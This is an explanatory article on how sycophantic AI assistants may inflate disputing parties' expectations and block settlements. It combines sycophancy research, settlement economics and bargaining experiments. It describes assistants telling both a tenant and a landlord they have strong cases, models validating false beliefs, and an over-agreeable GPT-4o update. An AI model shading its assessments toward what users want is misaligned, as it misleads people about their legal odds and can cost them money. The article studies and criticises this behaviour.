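# How sycophantic AI assistants affect users' beliefs in bargaining and dispute settlement

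## What sycophancy is and how disputes settle

Sycophancy in an AI assistant is a tendency to shift its answers towards what the user believes or wants when the facts don't justify it. Researchers usually study it with sums, medical questions and political opinions. It also matters in disputes over money, because many people in them now ask assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about their legal position. These disputes often end in a settlement, and a person who expects to win asks for more. If assistants lead both sides to expect a win, some settlements that would have left both better off may never happen.

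In a hypothetical dispute, a tenant moves out after three years, and the landlord keeps her whole $2,400 deposit to replace a stained carpet. The carpet was six years old when she moved in, and nobody photographed it. The landlord has an invoice from a carpet fitter, and the tenant has a text message from her first month that mentions "marks" in the living room. She gives an assistant these facts and asks whether she can get her money back. The assistant replies that landlords may not charge for ordinary wear, that the message is useful evidence, and that she has a strong case. That evening the landlord enters the same facts, including her message, and asks whether he can keep the deposit. The assistant tells him that the invoice documents his loss, that a vague remark about marks proves little, and that he has a strong case.

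Most of those remarks are defensible individually, but the two verdicts cannot both be right, because if her chances are good, his are poor. Real models do something similar. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. Who behaved badly is a less definite question than who would win a hearing, so the figure does not apply directly to legal advice.

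Many people could receive such advice. The British law reform charity JUSTICE and its research partners surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026 for *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Among 18-to-24-year-olds with a dispute, the share was 26%. Tenancy deposits, evictions and rent came up often in the conversations that participants shared. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) cites an American survey by the legal software company Clio, which used a broader measure and found that nearly one in four adults had used AI to answer a legal question of any kind. In the same survey, 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer.

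Neither number shows how many people asked for their odds. Many of the British users wanted a letter drafted or jargon explained, but some wanted a verdict. One described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed with their view of it.

### What counts as sycophancy

An assistant that agrees with a user may be correct. If the tenant had a dated photograph of the stain from the day she moved in, "You have a strong case" would be sound advice, even if it was also what she wanted to hear. The assistant could also change its answer without being sycophantic if she added the photograph halfway through the conversation, because the photograph bears on the outcome. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* makes both distinctions and treats an assessment as sycophantic when it shifts toward the conclusion the user hopes for. An assistant would do this if it gave the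 tenant a better forecast because she wrote that she was furious and certain to win.

The same post proposes a way to tell these apart. A tester gives the system the same facts and the same neutral task twice, with only one of the users hinting at the answer they want, and compares the conclusions, the confidence and the treatment of unfavourable law. The tester then changes a fact that ought to matter and checks whether the answer changes. Without this second step, an assistant that told everybody "it depends" would pass.

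People also mistake a warm tone for sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as sycophantic only if the user has given a cue, the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes it less accurate, less critical of the user's premises or less honest about uncertainty. By that definition, an assistant may tell the tenant that losing a deposit is miserable, as long as it doesn't change its assessment of the carpet.

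In practice, warmer models tend to be more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to give warmer responses and found error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks. In a summary of the work, they add that the warmer models were 40% more likely to validate a user's false beliefs (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026). A friendly tone is therefore weak evidence that any one answer is sycophantic, but a decent reason to check the model that produced it.

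Flattery should also be treated separately, because an inflated forecast, not praise, would keep the tenant from settling. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), experts disagree about much of what counts as sycophancy, but unwarranted praise is among the behaviours they recognise most consistently. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that, in several models, praise, agreement with a false claim and agreement with a true one correspond to different directions in the models' internal activity. They could turn each up or down with little effect on the others. A developer could therefore remove the praise without correcting the inflated forecast.

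Vennemeyer and colleagues used questions like 18 minus 12, and only those the model answered correctly without pressure from the user. A dispute over a deposit has no known correct answer like this, but researchers can still measure how far the model's answer moves with the user's view. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) estimates how much belief in a claim a user's message expresses, and how much the reply expresses, across many differently slanted messages about the same claim. A score of 20 means that the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. In August 2026, the leading models' scores ranged from roughly zero, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to 28, for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

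Those scores come from conversation. Every model went along with the claim more when the user assigned a task that took it for granted. Scores for the leading models rose to between 17 and 70, and Claude Fable 5's rose to 19. This may matter a good deal in disputes, because people often ask for a letter. The same model may give a tenant a fairly independent answer when she asks "do I have a case?" but write her a fierce, one-sided demand without comment when she asks for one.

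These findings apply only partly to legal advice. Botas and colleagues chose claims on which a user was unlikely to bring new evidence, but in a dispute nearly all the evidence comes from the user. Real tenants and landlords also type in different facts. The tenant leaves out the red wine, and the landlord leaves out the age of the carpet. Even an assistant with no sycophancy could then tell each of them that they were likely to win, and be accurate given what it had heard. The remedy is for the assistant to ask what the other side would say, which is a different skill from resisting the user's wishes.

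For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic had an automatic grader read about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of them. One common form was Claude agreeing outright that the other party was in the wrong when it had only the user's account. The two areas with high rates were relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%), and legal questions did not stand out. That is somewhat reassuring, but the rate was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back, which people in disputes have every reason to do. Anthropic's full report also rated 94% of the legal questions as high-stakes, according to ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026).

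### Why assistants do it

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with preference training, a stage many developers add after a model has learned to predict text and imitate good example answers. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to pick answers that agree with them, those answers score higher. The standard evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed a set of such comparisons in 2023 and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose.

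In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training makes a model more sycophantic. Under light training pressure, sycophancy grows if answers that endorse a mistaken user score higher on average than answers that correct the user. Under heavy pressure, a few agreeable answers with very high scores can be enough. The effect also depends on how undecided the model was before training. If it would have given the same verdict whatever the user believed, training has almost no sycophancy to amplify. This suggests that contested legal questions, which a model could plausibly decide either way, would be among those more prone to the effect, though Shapira and colleagues did not test legal disputes.

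In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The updated model had also been validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger, which would be unhelpful to someone drafting a demand letter.

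Preference training is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models. Before preference training began, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. The models were small, with three to eight billion parameters. A sizable part of the example answers used to train them also came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training, so human preferences may have influenced them indirectly. Still, the result suggests that fixing the ratings used in preference training may not be enough to cure sycophancy.

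### From grievance to settlement or judgment

A civil dispute begins when someone thinks that another person owes them money or has broken a duty. If they pursue the matter, they make a demand, often in a letter that names a sum and a deadline. The other side may pay, refuse, ignore the letter or make an offer, and the two may then haggle. A settlement is a contract that ends the dispute, typically with one side paying and the other dropping the claim. If they don't settle, the claimant can go to court, but the parties can still settle at any point up to judgment, even on the morning of the hearing.

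Very few filed cases reach trial. In the year to 30 September 2025, 407,379 civil cases ended in the federal trial courts, and 1,681 of them (0.4%) reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. The share was 4.3% in 1990, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*.

The tables sort cases by how far they had gone when they ended, so the 99.6% that ended before trial include dismissals and rulings by a judge as well as settlements, and the figure is not a settlement rate. The tables also leave out disputes that the parties settled before anyone filed, and cases in state courts, where a dispute over a deposit would normally go. The figures do show that few cases end in trial, so an influence on bargaining could affect many more people than ever go to trial.

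Suppose a neutral expert would give the tenant an even chance of recovering the full $2,400 from the landlord, so her claim is worth $1,200 on average, and a hearing would cost each of them $300 in fees and lost work. If both share the expert's view, the tenant should accept anything above $900 and the landlord should pay anything up to $1,500. These are their reservation values, meaning the least a plaintiff will accept and the most a defendant will pay rather than go to judgment. The amounts in between form the bargaining range. Any settlement in that range is better for both of them than a hearing, because neither would recover the $300 spent on it.

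If the tenant and the landlord instead each put their own chances of winning at 75%, she expects $1,800 from a hearing and will not take less than $1,500. He expects to lose only $600 and will not pay more than $900, so there is no longer a range of settlements both would accept. Economists and negotiators call this failure to settle an impasse. A judge then decides the case, while in other kinds of dispute an arbitrator decides or there is a strike. The estimate gap is the difference between the plaintiff's and the defendant's forecasts of the same outcome, here $1,200.

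Such a gap can arise without an assistant. Because of self-serving bias, the tendency to read the same evidence as favouring one's own side, users are usually somewhat too hopeful before they consult one. The harm attributable to sycophancy is only the assistant's further inflation of the user's estimate.

Calibration is the standard for judging the estimates. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 75% likely happen about three times in four. Checking this takes many cases, but readers can spot an error before a court rules if two forecasts for the same case contradict each other. If an assistant gives the tenant a 75% chance of winning and then, on identical facts, gives the landlord 75%, the two add up to 150%, so at least one is wrong.

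### The four links

For sycophancy to prevent a settlement, the assistant must first agree with the user. The user must then become more confident of winning, hold more firmly to a demand (or, as a defendant, to a refusal), and fail to settle as a result. Evidence that one of these steps happens does not show that the next one follows.

The second link has some support. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show that a perfectly rational person who mistakes slanted examples for fair ones grows more confident without getting nearer the truth. But users may also discount what they hear. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that people who leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices with advice from a measurably sycophantic chatbot than with no chat at all. An assistant is also seldom the only adviser.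 In the JUSTICE survey, chatbot users drew on 3.7 sources of help on average, and only 6% relied on the chatbot alone. However, chatbot users were less likely than other people to have gone to a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%).

A higher estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a higher demand, either. The tenant may believe that she would win and still take $1,000 because rent is due on Friday. Even if she does demand more, a deal may still be possible. If an assistant moves her estimate from 50% to 60% and the landlord's doesn't change, her minimum rises from $900 to $1,140, and he will still pay up to $1,500. They can still settle, probably on better terms for her. No settlement range remains only when her forecast of the award exceeds his by more than their combined costs of a hearing.

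## Theory: when inflated estimates prevent a settlement

This rule dates from the early 1970s. *An Economic Analysis of the Courts* (Landes 1974, first published in 1971) models how a prosecutor and a defendant choose between a trial and a guilty plea, and an appendix extends the model to civil suits. In the civil model, a trial becomes more likely as the plaintiff's estimates of liability and damages rise above the defendant's, and as trials get cheaper relative to settlements. *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (Posner 1973) reduced the rule to a short inequality, and John Gould published a related analysis in the same journal that year. Economists call this theory divergent expectations.

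### The settlement condition

Let J be the award if the plaintiff wins, and let Cp and Cd be what the plaintiff and the defendant would each spend on a trial. The plaintiff estimates her chance of winning at p, and the defendant estimates it at d. A defendant who is 70% sure of winning therefore has a d of 0.3.

The plaintiff expects pJ − Cp from a trial and won't settle for less. The defendant expects a trial to cost him dJ + Cd and won't pay more. A bargaining range exists if her minimum is no higher than his maximum, which rearranges to:

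(p − d)J ≤ Cp + Cd

The left side is the gap between the two parties' estimates in dollars, and the right side is the total they save by not going to trial.

Suppose a builder sues a homeowner for $100,000 for unpaid work. A trial would cost each of them $15,000, and both think the builder has a 50% chance of winning. She will accept anything above $35,000 and he will pay anything up to $65,000, so the settlement range is $30,000 wide. Each percentage point by which her estimate exceeds his narrows the range by $1,000. If the difference is more than 30 points, for instance if she puts her chance at 70% and he puts it at 35%, no settlement is acceptable to both.

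Posner wrote the inequality in terms of each side's estimate of its own chance of winning. In that form, a trial requires the two estimates to add up to more than 100%, and to more than 130% in the builder's case. Posner called this "mutual optimism" and thought it was a main cause of litigation.

An assistant can therefore be badly wrong without preventing any settlements. If it told both the builder and the homeowner that she had an 80% chance, the range would rise to $65,000–$95,000 and stay just as wide. The builder would overpay, but they could still settle. Sycophancy harms bargaining more than ordinary error does because it pulls the two estimates in opposite directions.

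Posner showed that higher stakes make a trial more likely once the two sides are optimistic enough for one to be possible, because their disagreement in dollars grows with J and the savings from settling don't. If the claim were for $1 million and trial costs stayed the same, a gap of 0.03 between the two sides' estimates of the builder's chance of winning would leave no settlement both would accept. The real effect is smaller because, as Posner acknowledged, people spend more on bigger cases.

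*Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* (Shavell, 1981) states the condition in terms of the expected judgment, so it also covers disagreement about the size of the award. Suppose the builder's assistant leaves her estimated chance of winning at 50% but persuades her that a court would award $120,000 if she won. She now expects $60,000, the same as if the assistant had raised her chance to 60%. An assistant that is accurate about the odds could therefore still prevent a settlement by overstating the damages.

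### When the loser pays

The condition above assumes that each side bears its own costs, which is the usual American rule. In England and much of continental Europe the loser pays the winner's costs as well. The builder would then pay nothing if she won and both sides' costs if she lost, so a trial is worth pJ − (1 − p)(Cp + Cd) to her. The homeowner expects it to cost him dJ + d(Cp + Cd). Setting her figure at or below his and collecting terms gives:

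(p − d)(J + Cp + Cd) ≤ Cp + Cd

Under the loser-pays rule, if both put her chance at 50%, the settlement range still runs from $35,000 to $65,000. But they can't settle if her estimate exceeds his by more than 23 percentage points ($30,000 divided by $130,000). Suppose she thinks her chance is 75% and he thinks it is 50%, so the most he will pay is $65,000 under either rule. They can settle under the American rule, where her minimum is $60,000, but not under the loser-pays rule, where it is $67,500. An optimist expects the other side to pay the legal costs, so those costs give her less reason to settle.

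This suggests that the same inflation would do more damage in England than in the United States, but two effects work in the other direction. When the loser pays, the difference between winning and losing is $130,000 instead of $100,000, and Shavell and Posner both note that larger stakes make people who dislike risk keener to settle. Posner also expected litigants to forecast more carefully when a wrong guess costs more. Neither effect would help much if an assistant has convinced a user that she can hardly lose, because she would see little risk and no reason to check her forecast.

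Shavell's result also depends on what the parties disagree about. If they agree on the plaintiff's chance of winning and differ only on the size of the award, the rule for who pays legal costs does not affect whether they settle.

### How much impasse inflation adds

The gap between the two sides' estimates varies from case to case. Suppose that without assistants, the gap across many disputes like the builder's follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.20. Plaintiffs are then as likely to rate their chances lower than defendants do as to rate them higher. The gap exceeds 0.30, one and a half standard deviations, in about 7% of cases, and those end in impasse.

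If an assistant inflates one side's estimate of its own prospects by 0.10, the average gap becomes 0.10, the threshold is only one standard deviation above it, and impasse rises to 16%. If assistants inflate both sides' estimates by 0.10, the average gap is 0.20 and impasse reaches 31%. The second inflated estimate adds 15 percentage points of impasse, compared with 9 for the first, because many more disputes are by then close to the threshold.

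The table gives the same calculation under other assumptions.

| | No inflation | 0.10 on one side | 0.10 on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own $15,000 | 7% | 16% | 31% |
| Loser pays all costs | 12% | 26% | 44% |
| Standard deviation of the gap falls to 0.12 | under 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Plaintiff's costs fall to $5,000 | 16% | 31% | 50% |
| Smaller deviation and lower costs together | 5% | 20% | 50% |

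These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The standard deviation of 0.20 and the inflation of 0.10 are assumptions. The true starting point is probably above 7% because of self-serving bias.

The calculation also assumes that people settle whenever a range exists. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, point out that a trial is certain if no sum would suit both sides, but that the sides may still fail to agree when one would. Impasse could therefore be more common than the table suggests.

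### Assistants that inform users or cut their costs

An assistant may also teach the builder some contract law, and experiments suggest that chatbots inform people as well as flatter them. Better information brings both estimates closer to the truth and therefore to each other. Posner made this point about discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand the other's evidence. In a worked example with as many pessimists as optimists, narrowing the spread of estimates raised the settlement rate from 69% to 80%.

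If assistants cut the standard deviation of the gap between the builder's and homeowner's estimates from 0.20 to 0.12 but inflate one side's estimate by 0.10, 5% of disputes end in impasse, compared with 7% without assistants. Sycophancy would still do harm, since an equally informative assistant that didn't flatter would bring impasse below 1%. If both sides' estimates are inflated by 0.10, impasse rises to 20%, and the added information no longer makes up for the flattery. The break-even point is a total inflation of 0.12, or 0.06 for each party.

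The 5% figure is rather optimistic, however, because it holds only if both parties are better informed and only one is flattered. Suppose the two sides make independent errors of equal size. If only the builder uses an assistant, the standard deviation of the gap would fall no lower than 0.14, even if the assistant removed all her random error. Inflation of 0.10 would then give an impasse rate of about 8%, slightly above the original rate.

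Assistants can also make it cheaper to sue. If the builder drafts her own documents with AI and her costs fall from $15,000 to $5,000, the minimum she will accept at a 50% chance of winning rises from $35,000 to $45,000. The settlement range now closes when the gap between the two sides' estimates reaches 0.20. The impasse rate is then 16% even with no inflation, the same rate that inflation of 0.10 on one side would have caused at the original costs. A rise in trials after people start using chatbots would therefore not show that sycophancy was responsible.

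Posner warned that cheaper litigation could raise the total cost of resolving disputes, and it does here. Average spending on trials rises from about $2,000 to about $3,200 per dispute, although each trial costs $10,000 less. Some older evidence suggests that people respond to costs this way. Landes found that paying defendants' legal fees in federal criminal courts was associated with more trials.

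Costs also determine who sues. In Shavell's model, a plaintiff sues only if her expected judgment at least covers her expected costs. The builder needs a 15% chance of winning if her costs are $15,000, and a 5% chance if they are $5,000. Lower costs help people with good small claims. At even odds, the same reduction in costs lowers the smallest claim worth bringing from $30,000 to $10,000. Lower costs also lead to more weak claims, and inflated estimates add to these. With costs of $15,000, a builder whose real chance is 10% will sue if her assistant has persuaded her that it is 20%. The percentages in the table leave out these extra cases because they apply only to disputes in which the plaintiff is prepared to go to trial.

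Negotiating also costs money, so Posner's full inequality subtracts the costs of settling from the savings of avoiding trial. If an assistant made exchanging offers cheaper as well as suing, the settlement range would shrink by less than if only suing became cheaper.

### Why a user may gain from optimism

An inflated estimate may also benefit the user if the dispute still settles. Suppose the builder and the homeowner always split the bargaining range evenly. If both estimates are 50%, they settle for $50,000. If an assistant raises the builder's estimate to 60%, her minimum rises to $45,000, the range runs from $45,000 to $65,000, and they settle for $55,000. Whenever they still settle, inflating her estimate by 10 percentage points gets her an extra $5,000 from the homeowner.

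She must weigh this against the extra trials. The next table assumes that her true chance is 50%, that the parties split any range evenly, and that the gaps vary as before, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The dollar figures are averages over settled and tried cases, including trial costs.

| Whose estimate is inflated by 0.10 | Impasse | Builder receives | Homeowner pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7% | $49,000 | $51,000 |
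| Builder's only | 16% | $51,800 | $56,600 |
| Homeowner's only | 16% | $43,400 | $48,200 |
| Both | 31% | $45,400 | $54,600 |

The builder and the homeowner are each better off with an inflated estimate, whatever the other does. Yet when both have one, each is about $3,600 worse off than if neither had. Because of this prisoner's dilemma, users may have little reason to complain about a sycophantic assistant or switch to a more candid one, even when they would all gain if everybody switched.

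*Asymmetric information, self-serving bias and the pretrial negotiation impasse* (Langlais, 2008) describes an evolutionary model by the legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill. In the model, optimism commits people to a tough position and so wins them better terms, but fewer cases settle if litigants in general are optimistic. The population ends up at a level of "cautious optimism". An assistant that inflated everyone's estimate equally would push people past that level, at least until they learned to discount the inflation.

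The private gain also depends on how people bargain. The even split assumes that the homeowner gives way in response to the builder's optimism, which he can do only if he knows about it and believes it is genuine. In Langlais's own model, the defendant makes a single final offer without knowing how biased the plaintiff is. Less biased plaintiffs accept it, and more biased ones refuse and go to trial, where on average they end up with less than the offer they turned down. In this setting, a plaintiff gains nothing when her assistant privately inflates her estimate, and she may lose a good deal. Real negotiations fall between these two cases. A long exchange of offers can show that the builder is serious, but a homeowner who suspects that a chatbot wrote her demand may not take it as a sign of anything.

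### Which cases reach trial

Inflated estimates matter more in some cases than in others. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein published a model of how disputes that reach trial differ from those that settle. Klerman and Lee set it out in detail. In a negligence case, for example, the defendant's conduct falls somewhere between very careful and very careless, and he is liable if it was more careless than the legal standard allows. Both parties know the standard but not exactly how careless the conduct was, so each estimates this with some random error and uses the estimate to work out the plaintiff's chance of winning.

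Suppose the plaintiff thinks the conduct was on the boundary, and the defendant thinks it was one standard deviation on the careful side. She puts her chance of winning at 50% and he puts it at 16%. That 34-point gap would send the $100,000 case to trial. Now suppose that both place the conduct two standard deviations further towards the careful side. They still disagree about the conduct by the same amount, but they put her chance at about 2% and 0.1%, and a gap that small won't prevent a settlement. Most cases that go to trial are therefore close ones.

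If the parties' errors are small, nearly all tried cases lie near the boundary, with about equal numbers on each side. Priest and Klein concluded that plaintiffs would then win about half of all trials, whatever the legal standard, provided that both parties had the same amount at stake.

They assumed that neither side's errors are biased in its own favour, but the model is easy to extend. Suppose an assistant makes the facts look better to its user by a quarter of a standard deviation. Her estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% in a close case, but only from 2% to 4% in a hopeless one. So if sycophancy works this way, it should mostly add trials in cases that were already close. Preference training may also make models more sycophantic in close cases. A cruder assistant that told everyone they had a strong case would do much of its damage in hopeless cases instead.

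The extension also predicts how often plaintiffs win at trial. If only plaintiffs have inflated estimates, they will take more cases to trial that fall just on the losing side of the boundary, and they will lose more often. If only defendants have inflated estimates, plaintiffs will win more often. If both sides' estimates are equally inflated, the two effects roughly cancel, so trials could become much more common while the share that plaintiffs win barely changes.

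Win rates are a noisy measure in any case. Klerman and Lee find strong support for the general point that tried cases aren't a random sample of disputes, but only modest support for the 50% prediction. Nearly every study that has tested the prediction finds a different win rate. One reason is that the parties' stakes often differ. A doctor sued for malpractice, for example, has a reputation to lose as well as money. Another reason is that the prediction holds only when parties forecast very accurately and almost all cases settle. Priest and Klein saw that about 1% of American cases went to trial and inferred that 99% settled, but courts dispose of many cases on motions, and Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate nearer two-thirds.

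The model has some support. Klerman and Lee describe 1995 work by Joel Waldfogel, which found that plaintiffs won close to half of trials in the kinds of case where trials were rare, but not in those where trials were common. Chang and Hubbard tested the model on about half a million Taiwanese cases and reported strongly suggestive evidence in its favour.

### Private information as a rival explanation

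One objection to divergent expectations is that offers reveal what each side believes, so the two estimates should move closer together. If the homeowner offers only $20,000, the builder learns that he rates her chances poorly, and he may know something that she doesn't. If she is sensible, she will lower her own estimate. Posner saw that offers carry information but doubted that they would close the gap between the estimates, since each side has a reason to make misleading offers. Friedman and Wittman (2003) report that later writers criticised the early models for lacking proper foundations in game theory.

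One reply is that people don't revise their estimates as much as they should. Experiments with a motorcycle-accident case support this, since people read the same file differently depending on the side they were assigned. An assistant could make this worse. If a builder asks an assistant why the homeowner's offer is so low and gets the answer that he is bluffing, she has a reason to ignore the offer, which is her best evidence of how he views the case.

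The other reply is that optimism isn't needed to explain impasse. Bebchuk (1984), in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, showed that parties can fail to settle because one of them knows more than the other. In the model, as Landeo (2014) describes it in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, the defendant knows how likely he is to lose and the plaintiff doesn't. She makes one demand, and if he rejects it they go to trial.

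Suppose that, in the builder's case, some homeowners have emails in which she agreed to a lower price. Against a homeowner with the emails, her chance of winning at trial is 30%, so he will pay up to $45,000 to settle. Against one without them, it is 70%, and he will pay up to $85,000. She knows that half of the homeowners have the emails but can't tell which, so she correctly puts her chance at 50%. If she demands $45,000, every homeowner accepts. If she demands $85,000, half accept and half go to trial, where she nets $15,000 on average, so she averages $50,000 overall. She therefore demands $85,000, and half of these disputes end in impasse.

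Neither party in this example is too optimistic. A settlement was possible, since the builder would have accepted $35,000 to avoid trial and a homeowner who knew he had the emails would have paid $45,000. They failed to settle because she held out for better terms in case he didn't have them. He could have shown her the emails, but as Posner noted, a party who does that loses the advantage of surprise if the talks fail.

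Inflated advice has a less regular effect in this account. When half of homeowners have the emails, raising her estimate to 60% changes nothing, because she was already making the high demand. If 60% of homeowners have the emails, her true chance is 46% and the high demand is worth only $43,000 to her. If she knows this, she demands $45,000 and everyone settles. If an assistant raises her estimate to 56%, she demands $85,000 and 60% of the disputes go to trial. Bebchuk's model has a range of defendants instead of two kinds, which would smooth out these jumps, but inflation in this account still does harm only by changing what people demand or accept.

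Langlais reports that when Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino added self-serving bias to Bebchuk's model, more bias in the uninformed plaintiff led to more trials, while more bias in the informed defendant could raise or lower the trial rate. If inflated estimates from assistants have the same effect, flattering the less informed party would prevent settlements more reliably than flattering the better informed one. The less informed party will often be a person without a lawyer in a dispute with an organisation that has records.

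*Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* (Waldfogel, 1998) contrasts the theories' predictions about who wins at trial, on which they disagree more sharply. Under divergent expectations, the plaintiff's win rate moves towards 50% as trials become rarer. Under private information, the informed party goes to trial only when it expects to win, so the plaintiff's win rate moves towards 100% if the plaintiff is the informed party and towards 0% if the defendant is. In the example with equal numbers of each kind of homeowner, the builder would win half of all disputes if they all went to trial, but she wins only 30% of the disputes that reach trial.

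The evidence is mixed on whether private information explains why cases go to trial. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which experts reviewed medical malpractice files and found that 10% of claims involving a real error went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. That is consistent with doctors knowing whether they made a mistake and settling if they did, although doctors' concern for their reputations could also explain why plaintiffs win so few of these trials. Langlais reports that Waldfogel found evidence against private information in cases that reach trial. Another study found that the parties differ in how well they can predict a court's decision, not in what they secretly know about fault. A good assistant could improve those predictions, but one that flatters the user could make them worse.

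In Bebchuk's model, as in the optimism account, cheaper trials and larger awards make impasse more likely. The two accounts differ on how much a more candid assistant would help. If impasse comes from optimism, most of the failed negotiations would settle if an assistant gave the builder and the homeowner the same honest estimate. If it comes from private information, the homeowner could get an honest estimate of her chances and still not know what the emails say. An assistant that told her which documents to ask for would help her more.

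## Laboratory experiments on litigants' self-serving bias

Researchers studying real lawsuits have difficulty telling optimism from private information, because each side keeps its forecast and some of its evidence to itself. An experimenter can separate the two by giving both sides the same case file. If plaintiffs still forecast larger awards than defendants, and the pairs whose forecasts are furthest apart fail to settle, hidden evidence can't be the reason. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein ran the best-known experiments of this kind with colleagues in the 1990s, most using one case about a motorcycle accident.

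### The motorcycle case

In one experiment, a student plays a motorcyclist suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident, and another student plays the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of witness statements, police reports, maps and testimony from both parties, which the researchers adapted from a real Texas case. Each student knows that the other has the same pages. They also know that a Texas judge has read the file and set an award that applies if they fail to settle, but they don't know the amount, which is $30,560. According to Landeo, the researchers did not use the original case's award because students might have suspected them of choosing a case with an unusually high or low one.

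Before negotiating, both students write down what they consider a fair settlement and their best guess at the judge's award. In the versions that pay cash, a guess within $5,000 of the actual award earns a $1 bonus. The other side never sees these answers, so neither student gains by exaggerating. The estimate gap is the motorcyclist's guess at the award minus the driver's.

The students then have 30 minutes to settle, in six five-minute rounds. They talk face to face, and at the end of each round both submit a sealed figure. If the driver's offer is at least as high as the motorcyclist's demand, they settle at the midpoint. Otherwise, each loses $5,000 in legal fees. According to Autor's lecture notes on the experiment, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the fees after an impasse total $25,000 a side, and every $10,000 in the case is worth $1 to the students.

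Under these rules, an agreement in the first round saves the pair $50,000 in fees, so a bargaining range exists unless the gap between their estimates is larger than that. The saving falls by $10,000 each round and reaches zero in the sixth. If two students care only about money and stick to forecasts that are $25,000 apart, they can settle in any of the first three rounds but not later.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that plaintiffs' guesses in this series of experiments averaged almost twice defendants'. Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993) describe an early version, with undergraduates and law students at two universities, in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*. The further apart a pair's guesses were, the less likely they were to settle.

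That correlation has more than one possible explanation. A combative student might both forecast a large award and refuse to compromise, without the forecast itself affecting the outcome. If so, an assistant that raised the forecast would not prevent any settlements.

### Learning one's side before or after reading

To test whether the bias itself causes impasse, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, varied when public policy and law students learned which side they were on. Some learned it before they read the file. Others learned it just before they began to bargain, after they had read the file, guessed the award and named a fair settlement. The researchers expected less bias in the second group because they thought people find it easier to read evidence in a slanted way than to revise a fair estimate they have already made.

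Both groups began bargaining with the same information, fees and two roles. The researchers controlled when students learned which side they were on, so combative students should have been about equally common in both groups. If the students who knew their side while reading settled less often, that early knowledge had to be the cause.

Students who learned their side early settled less often, and took longer when they did settle. Landeo reports that their forecasts and their ideas of a fair settlement both differed significantly by side. Babcock and colleagues report that students who learned their side late showed no self-serving bias. Autor adds that the timing no longer seems to matter once the analysis accounts for how differently the two members of a pair saw the case. This fits the view that knowing one's side prevents settlement by slanting one's judgement. But it is weaker evidence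 than the comparison between the groups, because the researchers controlled when students learned their side and only measured their judgements.

People in a real accident know from the start which side they are on, so Babcock and colleagues didn't propose the late assignment of roles as a remedy. People who ask an assistant about a dispute also know their side from the start. Many of them use the assistant to read some of the material, for example by pasting in a contract and asking what it means. The assistant is then helping them at the same stage when the bias formed in the experiment.

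### Listing weaknesses, and warnings that failed

The 1997 study tested the effect of having people list the weaknesses in their own case, which they could also do in a real dispute. Its participants were 98 MBA students in 49 pairs, and their results counted towards a course grade. After reading the file, the students in 23 of the pairs received a note saying that people in disputes often overlook such weaknesses and get a worse ruling than they expected. The note asked them to list the weaknesses in their own case, and nobody showed the list to the other side. The other 26 pairs bargained without the note.

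| | No list | Weaknesses listed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average estimate gap | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average fees, both sides together | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average rounds to settle, counting an impasse as seven | 4.08 | 2.39 |

These effects are large, but the impasse rates come from nine failures to settle in one group and one in the other. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference this large, though the true effect could be much smaller.

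Across both groups, the average gap was $6,562 for the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 for the ten that didn't. These figures fit the settlement condition because, given the fees, a pair with a gap of $41,800 has a narrow bargaining range in the first round and none after that, while a pair with a gap of $6,562 still has one in the fifth.

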